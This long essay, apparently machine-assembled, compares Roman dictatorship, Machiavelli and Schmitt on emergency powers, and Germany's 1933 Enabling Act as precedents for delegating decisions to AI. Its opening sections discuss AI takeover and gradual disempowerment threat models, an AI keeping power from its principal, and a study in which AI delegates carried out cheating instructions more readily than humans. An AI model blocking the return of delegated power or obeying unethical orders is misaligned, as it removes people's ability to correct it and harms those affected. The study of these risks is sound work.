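# Limits on Giving Away Power: Nondelegation, Enabling Acts and Emergency Powers as Precedents for Delegating to AI

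## How power is handed over, and the question AI raises

A person or body entitled to use a power delegates it by letting another use it in their place. Governments delegate constantly. Parliaments let ministers write regulations, ministers let officials decide individual claims, and in emergencies legislatures have let one person rule by decree. Lawmakers and judges have also tried to limit delegation. They have set time limits, attached instructions, kept ways to cancel the transfer and declared that some powers cannot be given away. These attempts range from the dictatorship of the Roman Republic to current law on decisions made by computer.

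That record has a new use now that people and institutions hand decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They do so mostly by choice, because AI seems quicker or more reliable than they are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists "humans delegating key decisions to AI systems" as a risk. One expert imagined people leaving more and more decisions to the tools of the two largest AI companies, whose owners would gain influence while their customers lost practice in thinking critically.

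### Delegation and abdication

Suppose a retired teacher hires an investment manager because she doesn't want to look after her savings herself. She is the principal, who holds a power and hands some of it over, and he is the delegate, who receives it. (Political scientists usually call him the "agent", but in AI that word means a system that acts on its own.) If she tells him to sell certain shares on Friday, his task is execution, because she has made the decision and he carries it out. If she tells him to keep the money safe and let it grow, he has discretion, because he chooses among many portfolios that would satisfy the instruction. The line between execution and discretion is not perfectly sharp, since even the Friday order lets him pick the hour.

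As long as the teacher can read the statements, change her instructions and close the account, she has delegated. If she instead signs everything over to a trust that he runs, under terms that bar her from directing him, inspecting his work or dismissing him, she has abdicated. The money may do just as well in the trust, but if it does badly, she can do nothing about it.

A long scale runs between these two arrangements. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, measure a delegate's "zone of discretion" as the powers it has received minus the instruments the principal keeps for constraining or reversing its decisions. Delegates at the far end, which the political scientist Giandomenico Majone calls trustees, hold broad powers more or less permanently and often govern the bodies that appointed them. Thatcher and Stone Sweet concede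 that nobody has worked out where on the scale an ordinary delegate becomes a trustee.

McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, instead holds that delegation becomes abdication when the delegate's interests conflict with the principal's and the principal has no effective check. By that test, placing a trust with a perfectly loyal manager would not be abdication. Defining abdication as loss of control is more useful for AI, because that definition still applies to a delegate with no conflicting interest.

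### Why principals delegate, and what can go wrong

Thatcher and Stone Sweet give four common reasons for delegating. The delegate may have expertise that the principal lacks. It may work faster, dealing with problems as they come up while the principal sets only the general terms. It may make the principal's promises believable, and it may take the blame for unpopular choices. A *Commissioned Book Review* of Neil Mitchell's *Why Delegate* adds the wish to save time and effort, and the need to settle disagreements.

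The teacher could have any of these motives. The manager knows the markets, and he can trade while she is on holiday. If the savings shrink, she can tell her children that it was his doing. Commitment differs from the other motives because it works only if the manager can refuse her instructions. If she knows that she panics whenever prices fall, she may want somebody who will refuse to sell when she calls in a fright.

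Political scientists have noticed the same oddity in government. Normally a principal does best with a delegate who shares its goals (the "ally principle"). Gilardi (2007), in *Same, But Different*, points out that delegation for the sake of commitment breaks this rule. It works only if the delegate does not share the principal's tendency to change its mind and the principal cannot influence the delegate's decisions. So commitment, though a legitimate reason to delegate, pushes towards the abdication end of the scale. Delegating to avoid blame causes a different problem. A contributor to EUROPP (2021), a blog on European politics, observes that once the aim is to save face, neither side can trust the other.

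In the standard theory, delegation carries two risks: the delegate usually knows more than the principal, and it may want something different. If the manager earns a fee on every trade, he has a reason to trade too often, and the teacher cannot easily tell whether a bad year was due to bad luck or bad management. Either risk is tolerable alone. A manager who knows more than the teacher but shares her goals will mostly serve her well, and she can catch a greedy one if she understands what he is doing.

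Lupia and McCubbins (2000), in *Representation or abdication?*, reject many scholars' conclusion that the two risks together turn delegation into abdication. As McCubbins summarises their joint work, delegation can succeed if either the principal can tell good actions by the delegate from bad ones or the delegate has an incentive to care about the principal's welfare. The principal does not have to become an expert. The teacher needs to know roughly how similar savers did that year, not how to pick shares.

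### What an aligned AI leaves unsolved

The manager could also be an AI system. Much AI safety research tries to remove the second risk by building systems whose goals do not differ from those of the people they serve. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an AI as aligned with an operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano called this "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. The definition covers only motives, so an aligned assistant may mistakenly buy apples for someone who prefers oranges. Greater knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

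Suppose the teacher has a system that is perfectly aligned in this sense. Tired of managing her money, she tells the system to take control of it permanently and not to give control back, even if she asks. She means it, and the instruction is lawful. A system that tries to do what she wants will carry it out. The outcome is the same as with the trust, though nobody has deceived or disobeyed her.

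Christiano's definition requires a well-aligned system to care about finding out what the operator wants, and to consider how important a decision is when choosing whether to ask. Such a system would presumably warn the teacher that the step is permanent. But if she has thought about it and still says yes, the definition gives the system no grounds to refuse.

The harder problem comes a year later, when she wants the money back and the system has to decide which of her wishes to follow. Christiano admits that "what H wants" is an even more problematic notion than "trying". The problem is worse for a state, because the principal is a body whose members change at elections. A system aligned with this year's majority could, by following its wishes, keep a power from the next majority.

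Surrendering authority is not always harmful. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, does not treat deference as a problem in itself, since adults sometimes choose relationships in which they cede authority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence over consequential decisions and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it, so dependence or temporary delegation alone does not qualify.

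A principal can also gradually abdicate without giving any such instruction. Suppose the teacher's system may only recommend trades, and she approves each one. After two hundred good recommendations she stops reading them, though she still formally makes every decision. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes a system that can only talk as becoming an actor as fast as its user stops second-guessing it. So even if a safety check at launch shows that no single answer can do much harm, later use will change how much harm an answer can do.

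### Gradual disempowerment

Most writing on AI and the loss of human power concerns the seizure of power. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, assumes that AI systems seek power and asks what people would lose to them. The most sweeping loss he describes is "disenfranchisement", in which humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could reach much the same condition by willingly handing over power in many small steps.

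Kulveit and colleagues start from the reasons institutions have served people, however imperfectly. Some are explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice. The others are implicit and come from institutions' dependence on people. A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and a firm needs workers and customers. People who are needed can bargain or refuse. If AI systems do the work, institutions need people less, and people lose bargaining power even if they keep their formal rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens' work and taxes.

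Competition drives these transfers. 80,000 Hours' problem profile *Gradual disempowerment* describes a likely order of events. The first firms and politicians to rely on AI benefit, and their rivals copy them. Later, a company's share price falls when its board tries to overrule its AI's advice, and officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them. Meanwhile, there is less reason to train people for work that machines do, so people lose the skills they would need to take that work back. Problems also spread between institutions, since rich companies have always influenced governments.

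Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI with its user does not stop this process. The systems would faithfully serve firms and ministries, which had stayed tied to ordinary people partly because they needed them. No one decides how much power is handed over in total. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that humanity as a whole has no defined seat of authority, so it can gradually lose control through local delegations, many of them rational. The teacher can end her own delegation by closing her account, but no one is in a position to do that for humanity.

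This argument describes a mechanism, and people disagree about how likely it is. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain, and its list of counterarguments includes the hope that advanced AI will help people through the problem. A fuller version of this objection is that people who hold power generally want to keep it. If they have aligned AI advisers, they can ask whether a proposed arrangement will take away their power, get an honest answer and choose differently.

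The usual reply again appeals to competition. If one firm tells its systems to grow as fast as they can, and another adds the condition that its directors must stay in charge, the first should win. Yet it is not obvious that the condition would slow the second firm much. If every decision has to wait for a director, the delays recur daily and the disadvantage grows as the machines get faster. If the directors only set the aims and keep the right to switch the system off, the disadvantage may be trivial. The objection looks stronger for owners and heads of government, who would keep a legal claim on the results, than for people whose influence came from being needed.

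### Five questions for any transfer of power

Transfers of power that lie centuries apart become comparable once one asks the same things about each.

1. What did the principal hand over? It may be execution alone or wide discretion. The US rule that Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" is an attempt to keep the answer narrow.
2. For how long? A one-year contract with the manager lapses unless the teacher renews it. An open-ended one continues unless she acts.
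3. Who could review the delegate's use of the power? McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguish "police patrols", in which the principal goes looking for misconduct, from "fire alarms", in which it waits for those affected to complain.
4. Who could end the transfer? *Reversing delegation* (2022) describes public bodies whose decisions elected politicians can override only under strict conditions, if at all. McCubbins adds that where several bodies must agree to overrule a delegate, it need please only one of them. The difficulty is greatest where the delegate can itself block the return of the power, which is the retrieval problem.
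5. Could the principal still do the job? That takes fallback capacity: trained people, records and procedures that work without the delegate.

Lawyers have paid the fifth question less attention than the others, and AI makes it pressing. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which each decision that bypasses people leaves an institution less able to judge the next one. People eventually lack the expertise to contest anything, though they keep their votes and formal authority. A teacher who has not looked at a statement for ten years is in this position, whatever rights her contract gives her.

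The legal precedents should be applied to AI with care, because nearly all their delegates were human. McCubbins explains that officials anticipate politicians' reactions because politicians could cut their programmes or end their careers, and it is unclear what would have the same effect on software. Humans also balk at some orders. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave human and machine delegates instructions to cheat, and the machines were far more likely to carry out the fully unethical ones. Task-specific prohibitions reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

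The experiment concerned cheating, so it is only indirect evidence about how an AI would respond to an order to take a power and keep it. But such an order has often needed the cooperation of many officials, any of whom might have hesitated. The precedents can also overstate the danger, because much of the old law guards against ambitious men and an aligned AI might have no such ambition.

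## The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic had a regular procedure for lending great power to one man, the dictator, and getting it back. By the usual count, Romans appointed a dictator more than eighty times between 501 and 202 BC, and none of these dictators seized the state. The word "dictator" has a bad name largely because of Sulla and Julius Caesar, two generals who took the title during the civil wars of the first century BC and ignored most of its limits.

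Rome needed the dictatorship because it had divided power thoroughly. After expelling their last king, the Romans elected two consuls every year, and each could veto the other. Lower elected officials ran their own departments and did not report to the consuls the way ministers report to a prime minister. The Senate, made up mostly of former officials, could only advise. This made a new king unlikely, but it could also leave the government deadlocked when an enemy army was nearby.

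### How Rome appointed a dictator

The Romans had no written constitution, so historians work out the rules from what people did. Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, describes the usual steps.

1. The Senate advised the consuls to appoint a dictator. They were free to ignore the advice, but the sources record only one refusal, in 431 BC.
2. One consul named the dictator. If the two could not agree, they drew lots for the right to choose. A consul could name anyone except himself.
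3. An old voting assembly may then have confirmed the dictator's power of command. There is no known case of it refusing.
4. The appointment carried a stated task. Most often this was "for the business to be done", which in practice meant a war. Other dictators held elections while both consuls were away, put down sedition or hammered a ritual nail into the temple of Jupiter.
5. The dictator picked a deputy, the master of the horse, whom he could not afterwards dismiss.
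6. He resigned when he had finished the task, and on the traditional account after six months at the latest.

The ban on naming oneself separated the person who declared an emergency from the person who gained power by it. The Senate said that there was a crisis, and a consul chose someone else as dictator. The consul had little to gain from inventing an emergency, since he then had to obey his own nominee. Machiavelli, in *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, written in the 1510s, thought that the Romans left the choice to the consuls to soften this humiliation, because people mind an injury less when they inflict it on themselves.

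The separation was not complete, because a consul could still become dictator if his colleague named him. It also did not guarantee a sensible choice. In 249 BC the Senate told Publius Claudius Pulcher, who had just bungled a military command, to appoint a dictator, and he angrily named his own freedman (a former slave). The Romans made the man step down but accepted the appointment as valid and entered his name in the official list.

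Later admirers of the office often overlooked this part of the design. Rousseau wanted a dictator for his ideal republic but, as Kalyvas points out in *Dictatorship*, Rousseau never settled who would declare the emergency or appoint the dictator, and his republic had no senate or consuls to do it. Spinoza worried more about giving such power to one person. He proposed a permanent council instead, with too many members to divide the state among themselves or conspire.

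### What stayed out of the dictator's reach

Outside the city, a dictator had twenty-four attendants walking before him with rods and axes, twice as many as a consul had. Livy's *Ab urbe condita*, a history of Rome written some five centuries after the first appointment, describes the fear these axes caused. People could ask one consul for help against the other, but a dictator had no equal, and there was no appeal from his decisions.

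Even so, the other officials kept their posts, and the stated task limited what a dictator could do. In 494 BC the consuls appointed Manius Valerius dictator to deal with a military crisis. He beat the enemy, then urged the Senate to compromise with the plebeians, the common citizens, who were in revolt. When the Senate refused, Valerius said his powers did not extend to settling the quarrel, and he resigned. In 216 BC, after a large part of the Senate had died at the battle of Cannae, Marcus Fabius Buteo became dictator to enrol new senators. He said he had no authority to remove any of the old ones.

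It is harder to say whether a dictator could change the constitution. Devereaux says a dictator could not make law on his own but could put proposals to the voting assemblies. Van den Berge, in *Roman Dictatorship*, cites the political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar, who found seven dictators whose laws significantly altered the structure of government. These accounts are compatible if the assemblies voted for those laws. In that case, a dictator could change the constitution, but only with the assemblies' consent.

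Scholars also disagree about what checks remained on a dictator. Van den Berge and Kalyvas hold that citizens lost their right of appeal to the people. Others think that citizens kept it, and that at least some dictators could be prosecuted after leaving office. The tribunes, whom the plebeians elected to protect them, could veto acts of government. Kalyvas says that this veto could lapse during a dictatorship, while Devereaux places the tribunes outside the dictator's power altogether. Part of the disagreement may come from treating three centuries as one period, since the tribunes were much stronger by the third century BC than at the start.

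The question mattered most to the plebeians. In a debate that Livy reports, the senator Appius Claudius complains that consuls can only make threats as long as offenders may appeal to their fellow offenders, and he calls for a dictator to end the unrest. Kalyvas, who relies especially on the Greek historian Dionysius of Halicarnassus, concludes that the patricians, Rome's hereditary upper class, created the office partly as a weapon against the poor. Most recorded dictators had a war to fight or a routine duty to perform, so controlling the poor cannot have been the office's only purpose. Still, the Senate and consuls were the principal, and the plebeians had little say in a transfer of power that could remove their legal protection.

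### The record before 202 BC

Devereaux counts about 85 dictatorships held by roughly 70 men between 501 and 202 BC. Van den Berge gives 88. The best-known dictator, Cincinnatus, is supposed to have left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a Roman army and resigned after fifteen days. He, or perhaps a relative, was dictator in 439 BC and resigned after twenty-one days. Devereaux thinks only the speed of these resignations was unusual. The term was so short that a dictator had little to gain from serving all of it, and one who resigned early and conspicuously earned political credit.

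Recent work casts doubt on the six-month limit. Van den Berge reports that the legal historian Marc de Wilde found six of 94 recorded dictators who seem to have stayed well beyond six months, apparently without controversy. Mark Wilson, whose *Dictator* (2022) is the fullest recent history of the office, doubts that any general six-month rule existed. According to a review in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, he suggests that such a limit may have bound the very first dictators, then fallen out of use because they set the example of resigning once the job was done. The review mentions only one dictator in 66 cases who tried to hold on to the office beyond his mandate.

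If Wilson is right, a Roman dictator's power ended when the need for it did, whereas a modern sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date. The Roman limit adapts better to a long war, but somebody has to judge when the need is over, and in Rome that was usually the dictator himself.

The record of the early dictatorship is uncertain. Livy could not establish who the first dictator was. He prefers Titus Larcius because the oldest authorities name him and because Larcius, unlike the rival candidate, had already been consul. Van den Berge describes the sources for the early Republic as a mixture of myth, legend and recorded history, though scholars increasingly accept that much of Livy reflects real events. Livy also wanted to give his readers examples of good and bad character, and Cincinnatus suits that purpose well enough to raise doubts about his story.

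The perfect record is therefore somewhat less reliable than it looks. Accounts of its first century or so may reflect what later Romans admired more than what dictators did. The later cases are more solid, and they include twelve dictatorships during Hannibal's invasion of Italy (218 to 203 BC). None of these dictators stayed in power, although fear of defeat gave an ambitious man his best excuse to do so. Romans would also have found it hard to forget an attempt to seize the city.

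Devereaux attributes this success to dictators' lack of means to overthrow the state. Their soldiers were citizens called up for a campaign, who would have had to help abolish their own voting assemblies, and no dictator commanded them long enough to win their personal loyalty. Other officials could stop cooperating with a dictator who overstayed his term. Van den Berge puts more weight on *fides*, the good faith that Romans expected of anyone holding a public trust and treated as a moral, religious and legal duty. Wilson's view is similar. Díaz Fernández (2023), in *Mark B. Wilson, Dictator. The Evolution of the Roman Dictatorship*, summarises Wilson as arguing that the office rested on need, trust and custom.

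These explanations depend on each other. Officials and soldiers can stop a dictator only if they agree on when he has gone too far, and in Rome custom set that limit. But custom alone would have been a weak defence against a man with a loyal army, and it eventually failed to stop such men.

### Sulla and Caesar

After 202 BC the Romans appointed no dictator for 120 years. Their wars had moved overseas, and they gave command of them to proconsuls, who held a consul's powers in a province but had no colleague who could veto their decisions. The Senate also grew stronger and preferred to handle crises itself. So Rome stopped using an emergency power that ended with the emergency, and relied increasingly on commands that it could keep extending. Gaius Marius, for example, held command continuously from 107 to 100 BC.

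Sulla had led an army for three years when his enemies in Rome took away his next command in 88 BC, so he marched on the city. He then took the same army east, came back with it in 83 BC and won a civil war that left Rome without consuls. By custom, the Senate would then choose an *interrex*, an official who served for five days and whose only job was to hold an election for new consuls.

According to Appian's *Civil Wars*, a Greek history from the second century AD, the Senate chose Valerius Flaccus and expected him to hold the election. But Sulla wrote to Flaccus that Rome needed a dictator, who should serve for no fixed time but until the city, Italy and the government were stable again, and that he himself could be useful in that role. The assembly passed a law to this effect, the *lex Valeria*, in 82 BC. In Appian's account, the Romans were unwilling, but they had no other elections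 left and welcomed this one as an "image and semblance of freedom".

Sulla had declared the emergency, designed the office and put himself forward for it. He had also made refusal dangerous. Around this time he convened the Senate where its members could hear his soldiers killing six thousand prisoners.

Caesar had commanded an army in Gaul from 58 to 50 BC before he turned it on the Republic. He first became dictator in 49 BC, again through a special law, and gave up the post after eleven days. He took it again for about a year, then received it for ten years in 46 BC and for life in early 44 BC.

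| | Customary dictator | Sulla | Caesar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | By a consul, on the Senate's advice | By a law that he had asked for | By special law |
| Task | One stated job | Writing laws and settling the state | Elections at first, later settling the state |
| Term | Until the job was done, by tradition six months at most | None set | Repeated terms, then life |
| New laws | Only with an assembly's vote | On his own authority | On his own authority |
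| Tribunes | Probably free to obstruct him | No power over him | Threatened with violence |
| End | Resigned | Resigned by 79 BC | Assassinated in March 44 BC |

No one could enforce the old limits, because the people who might have enforced them were dead, frightened or dependent on Sulla. The assembly still had to vote, but it did so under threat. Rome had no written constitution that could invalidate a new law, so a single law could create a new kind of dictator. Most importantly, the armies now sided with Sulla. His soldiers had served under him for years and looked to him for land, and if he lost, their service might be treated as a crime.

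Yet Sulla did resign. Appian found it almost incredible that a man who had taken such risks to win power should give it up when nobody was pressing him. Sulla still had 120,000 veterans across Italy and more than 10,000 slaves he had freed, who bore his name. Appian also tells of a boy who followed Sulla home, shouting abuse. Sulla took it calmly and remarked that this boy would stop the next man with such power from laying it down. The Republic got its power back because Sulla chose to return it, so his resignation does not solve the retrieval problem.

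Sulla also could not undo his own example. His former lieutenants soon repealed key parts of his reforms. Another of his laws kept the consuls in Italy. According to Devereaux, this made Rome rely even more on a few generals with long commands abroad, and Caesar became one of them. After Caesar's death, Mark Antony passed a law that made it a capital offence to propose a dictator or accept the office. The Romans still offered the dictatorship to Augustus, Caesar's heir, in 22 BC. He had found other ways to rule alone and turned it down.

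### Machiavelli and the ten lawmakers

Some writers blamed the dictatorship for Rome's later tyranny. Machiavelli replied that they had confused the title with the power behind it. He argued that Caesar would have found another title if this one had not existed, since "it is forces that easily acquire names, not names forces". He blamed Rome's ruin on long military commands instead.

He defends the earlier dictators by pointing to the limits on their power. They served for a short time, to deal with one danger. Within that task they could act without consulting anyone and punish without appeal, but they could not take authority away from the Senate or the people, or replace the city's institutions. To exceed these limits, a dictator would have needed great wealth and many followers, which nobody could acquire in an uncorrupted republic.

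Machiavelli also thought that a republic without such an office was in more danger than one with it. Ordinary procedures are slow because many people have to agree. When a threat is urgent, a republic with no lawful shortcut must break its rules or perish. Breaking them may do good at the time, but it creates a habit that others can later use for bad ends. This is still a good reason to set out emergency powers in advance, but only powers with real limits.

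Machiavelli's hardest case was the decemvirate. In 451 BC the Romans freely chose ten men to write a code of laws, and both sides in the city's long class struggle agreed to give them unrestricted power. The commons disliked the consuls and the nobles disliked the tribunes, so both sides were willing to give up these checks on power. The ten became oppressive in their second year. According to tradition, they stayed on when their term ended and resigned only after the soldiers and plebeians had walked out of the city.

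The Decemvirate seems to refute Machiavelli's claim that power does harm only when someone takes it, not when people grant it by free vote. He answers in the next chapter, *Why the creation of the Decemvirate in Rome*, that a free vote is safe only if the people grant limited power for a reasonable time, and he considers a year or more dangerous. A dictator worked alongside consuls, tribunes and senators whose authority he could not remove. The decemvirs ruled without consuls or tribunes, their decisions could not be appealed, and they could make whatever laws they liked.

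In the first chapter, Machiavelli lists an uncorrupted people among Rome's protections, but in the second he says that even such a people has no security against absolute power, which corrupts them very quickly and soon attracts supporters. Protection therefore depends mostly on the limits placed on power. Rome recovered its freedom from the decemvirs partly because they still needed soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will remove this kind of dependence.

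### Preserving an order or replacing it

In 1921, Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who later supported the Nazis, generalized a similar contrast into two kinds of dictatorship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, a commissioned (or "commissarial") dictator receives power for a limited time to defend an existing constitution, if necessary by force outside the law, while a sovereign dictator sets out to create a new one and claims to act in the name of the people. Schmitt took the Roman office as the model of the commissioned kind and traced the sovereign kind to the French Revolution. Docupedia's *Dictatorship* quotes his warning that a dictatorship which does not aim to make itself redundant is "an arbitrary despotism".

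The distinction is useful because a principal can apply it before transferring power. If the grant lets the delegate rewrite the rules for ending it, the principal is relying on the delegate's goodwill. The delegate's stated aims are a less reliable guide. Sulla said he was restoring the old Republic, and he may have meant it, but he had asked for the power to remake it. Defenders of Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 could likewise present it as a response to an emergency.

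Schmitt's categories also raise the question of whether Rome had one dictatorship or two. Devereaux says two, because Sulla's office differed from the old one in its appointment procedure, term and powers. He compares Sulla's use of the title to a modern German chancellor reviving the title of Kaiser. Wilson places the break later, with Caesar. In his reading, Sulla largely followed the traditional pattern and even resigned when he thought his task complete, while Caesar broke the trust on which the office depended. Sulla's lack of a fixed term matters less to Wilson, who doubts that the old dictators had one.

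Kalyvas disagrees with Schmitt, arguing that the idea of dictatorship has kept the same core from Rome to the twentieth century: in a crisis, survival comes first, and power is temporarily freed from its normal limits. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had gone further in the seventeenth century and called the Roman dictator a temporary sovereign, because nobody could annul his acts while he held office.

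The ideas behind the two offices are continuous, but this does not show that the offices were equally dangerous. Grotius's description fits Sulla much better than it fits Valerius or Buteo, who did not go beyond their tasks. Some of the evidence that the early office was tyrannical is also late. Kalyvas's own earlier article, *The Tyranny of Dictatorship* (2007), traces the pairing of dictator and tyrant to Dionysius and Appian, who both wrote after Caesar's death. Díaz Fernández warns that such late sources tend to interpret the early dictators in light of Sulla and Caesar.

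## Germany's Enabling Act of 1933

On 23 March 1933 the Reichstag, the German parliament, gave Adolf Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without parliamentary approval. Hitler had been chancellor for less than two months. The deputies voted with armed men nearby, as the Roman assembly had when it made Sulla dictator. Sulla had already won a civil war by then, but Hitler still needed votes from parties that had campaigned against him. He got those votes and never gave the power back.

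### The five articles

The act is very short. In the English text in German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)*, its five articles amount to this:

1. The cabinet may make national laws, as parliament does. This includes laws on the budget and on borrowing.
2. These laws may depart from the constitution, provided that they do not affect the institution of the Reichstag or of the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the state governments. The president keeps his powers.
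3. The chancellor prepares the laws and publishes them, and they normally take effect the next day. The constitution's rules on passing laws do not apply.
4. The cabinet may make treaties on legislative matters without parliament's consent.
5. The act lapses on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another cabinet replaces the present one.

The act had an end date, a condition for ending sooner and a list of protected institutions, but it did not limit the subjects of the cabinet's laws or require anyone to review them. Because those laws could depart from the constitution, the act came close to what Schmitt called sovereign dictatorship, despite its end date.

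### Rule by decree before Hitler

German deputies were used to letting others legislate. Article 48 of the 1919 constitution allowed the president to take emergency measures and suspend certain basic rights when public order was in serious danger. The Reichstag could cancel these measures by majority vote, but the president could dissolve the Reichstag. When the deputies cancelled a set of economic decrees in July 1930, President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued similar decrees. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while the president issued about sixty emergency decrees.

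Enabling acts were already familiar in Germany by 1933. The Reichstag had passed one at the start of the First World War and two more during the hyperinflation of 1923. The act of October 1923 would lapse if the coalition parties changed, and it did within weeks, when the Social Democrats left the government. The December act required the cabinet to consult a parliamentary committee and ended on schedule in February 1924. Parliament got its power back both times. Researchers at the Bundestag, the present German parliament, point out that the familiar name helped Hitler keep up a democratic façade.

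Hitler had wanted an enabling act for some time. Schneider (1953) quotes an official statement on Hitler's talks with Hindenburg in November 1932, in which Hitler already expected the Reichstag to pass one for a cabinet he led.

On 27 February 1933 the Reichstag building burned. Hitler blamed the Communists, and the next day Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press and let the police hold people without trial. It also let the national government take over the state governments. But these powers depended on the president's signature, and a majority of the Reichstag could in principle cancel them, two limits that an enabling act would remove for the cabinet.

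### The vote of 23 March

In the election of 5 March, the Nazis won 288 of 647 seats. Their nationalist partners won another 52, which gave them a majority together. But to change the constitution, two-thirds of all deputies, 432, had to be present, and two-thirds of those present had to vote for it.

The Nazis kept all 81 Communists and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats from taking their seats, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*. Of the 538 deputies who voted, 444 supported the bill. All 94 votes against it came from Social Democrats.

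According to a Bundestag fact sheet, the bill would have had its two-thirds majority even with the Communists present, so the arrests alone did not decide the result. The parties that could have stopped it were the Catholic Centre Party, with 73 seats, and the Catholic Bavarian People's Party, with 19. But the arrests did change how many of their deputies would have had to oppose the bill to defeat it.

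| Situation | Votes for | Deputies voting | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual vote | 444 | 538 | 359 | Passes |
| All absent deputies attend and vote against | 444 | 647 | 432 | Passes |
| Actual attendance, but the Centre votes against | 372 | 538 | 359 | Passes |
| Actual attendance, but both Catholic parties vote against | 353 | 538 | 359 | Fails |
| Full attendance, and the Centre votes against | 372 | 647 | 432 | Fails |

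In a full house, then, the Centre could have blocked the bill alone. With the left depleted, it also needed its Bavarian allies.

Deputies could also try to stop the bill by staying away. The Communists and Social Democrats held 201 seats, so if fifteen others had joined a boycott, too few deputies would have been present for a valid vote. The government prepared for this. The Reichstagsprotokolle, the official parliamentary records, list a motion by the Nazi interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, and the nationalist Ernst Oberfohren to let the Reichstag exclude members who took no part in its work and to count members liable to exclusion as present. The Reichstag adopted the change before it voted on the bill. The historian Richard Evans describes a cruder manoeuvre, which Evans considers illegal, in which Hermann Göring, who presided, left the Communists out of the total. The 538 deputies in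 the hall were enough to meet the old requirement anyway.

The Social Democrats had considered a boycott. In SPD Stuttgart's *Otto Wels*, the deputy Josef Felder recalls that several colleagues wanted to send Göring a sharp resolution and go home. Otto Wels, the party's leader, opposed this, and most of the group agreed.

The deputies met in an opera house, with members of the SA, the Nazi party's militia, standing inside and outside. A crowd shouted that there would be trouble unless the government got full powers. Wels gave the only speech against the bill. Reinhold Maier of the small State Party complained that it contained no explicit safeguards for basic rights, but said his party would vote for it.

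The Centre's chairman, a priest named Ludwig Kaas, had negotiated with Hitler beforehand. He wanted protection for Catholic schools, Catholic civil servants and the party itself. Hitler included much of this in his speech and claimed he would use the new power only in emergencies. Kaas had asked for the promises in writing, but when the vote came he had only an assurance that the letter was on its way, and it never arrived. The promises were not in the act either, so no court could have enforced them.

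The Reichsrat approved the act unanimously that evening. Its members represented the state governments, which the Nazis had by then used the fire decree to take over.

### What became of the safeguards

Article 2 protected the Reichstag only as an institution, and it survived as one. In July 1933 a cabinet law made the Nazi party the only legal party, and after the next election the Reichstag contained only Nazis and non-members who sat as their guests. On 30 January 1934 these deputies amended the constitution to abolish the state parliaments and to let the cabinet make new constitutional law. Two weeks later the cabinet abolished the Reichsrat. This contradicted the Enabling Act, but the cabinet could now rely on the January amendment instead.

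In August 1934, as Hindenburg was dying, the cabinet used the Enabling Act to justify merging the presidency with the office of chancellor, even though the act's text protected the president's powers.

The clause about a change of government also failed, but less visibly. In June 1933 Alfred Hugenberg, the nationalist leader, resigned from the cabinet, and his party dissolved itself. The October 1923 act would have lapsed then, because its clause covered a change in the coalition's parties. The 1933 act would lapse only if the cabinet was replaced, and no one in authority claimed that it had been. Once Hitler was also head of state, no one else could lawfully appoint a different chancellor.

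The act had an end date, but a Reichstag of deputies Hitler had chosen renewed it in 1937 and again in 1939. In 1943 Hitler extended it himself, without setting a new date. The Allies repealed it in September 1945. An expiry date forces whoever holds a power to ask for it again, but other governments have also had little trouble getting renewals.

Conservatives had also counted on an implicit safeguard. The act empowered the whole cabinet, in which Hitler, Frick and Göring were at first the only Nazis. But ministers soon stopped debating laws seriously, and after 1938 the full cabinet never met. A committee that was supposed to keep the other parties informed met only three times.

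Judges could still have objected but did not because, according to the Holocaust Memorial Museum, they saw the government as legitimate and themselves as servants of the state. Every other safeguard depended on a body that Hitler could abolish or fill with his own people, using the power that the act was meant to limit.

### Why the deputies agreed

In *Ruling Oneself Out*, Ermakoff (2008) asks why experienced politicians would vote themselves out of power. He compares the Reichstag's decision with the French parliament's decision of 10 July 1940, shortly after Germany defeated France. Meeting at Vichy, deputies and senators voted 569 to 80 to let Marshal Philippe Pétain's government write a new constitution. The nation was supposed to ratify it, but Pétain never held the vote. On 11 July he took over executive and legislative power and adjourned both chambers indefinitely.

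Ermakoff distinguishes abdication from ordinary surrender, calling it "surrender that legitimizes one's surrender" (quoted in *Non-action in times of catastrophe*, 2019). A group that abdicates gives up its power and also declares that the new holder is entitled to it.

Fear alone does not explain why the Centre's deputies voted for the Enabling Act. In Politika's *Abdication and political collapse*, Ermakoff points out that the Social Democrats were in more danger and still voted no. Some of them had considered abstaining in the hope of reaching an accommodation with the regime, which suggests they thought they still had something to lose. But the Centre might not have voted yes without the threats.

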